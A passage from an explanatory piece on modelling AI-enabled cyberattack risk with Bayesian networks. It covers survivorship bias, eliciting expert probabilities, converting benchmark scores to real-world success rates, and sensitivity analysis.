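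The network model can also be used to infer causes from results. In the example, 92% of successful intrusions happen where there is no security team (0.36 ÷ 0.39). An analyst who saw only successful intrusions would conclude that the difficulty of spreading limits attackers and that stealth hardly matters, even though the two stages are equally important across all the networks. This is survivorship bias again, but here the model can correct for it if someone supplies the missing failure rates.

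Supplying these probabilities takes a lot of judgement. An event with four yes-or-no causes needs 16 of them, and a network with ten such events needs 160. Jackson and colleagues want benchmarks, red team exercises and other evaluations to provide the evidence. However, a model's score on a cyber range isn't its chance of success in a real company, so an expert has to convert one into the other. Google DeepMind's survey asked specialists for labour costs, which they can estimate more easily because they have done the work themselves. Few specialists have seen enough failed intrusions to say how often a ransomware group loses its foothold in the first hour.

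The main advantage of a Bayesian network is that it shows which guesses matter. An evaluator can vary each probability over a plausible range and see whether the ranking of the stages changes. In the example above, better data on how many companies have attentive defenders would help more than a more precise test score for any model. Jackson and colleagues' own case study was on phishing, which comes at the start of an intrusion. A similar study of lateral movement or persistence would have less data and rely even more on experts.
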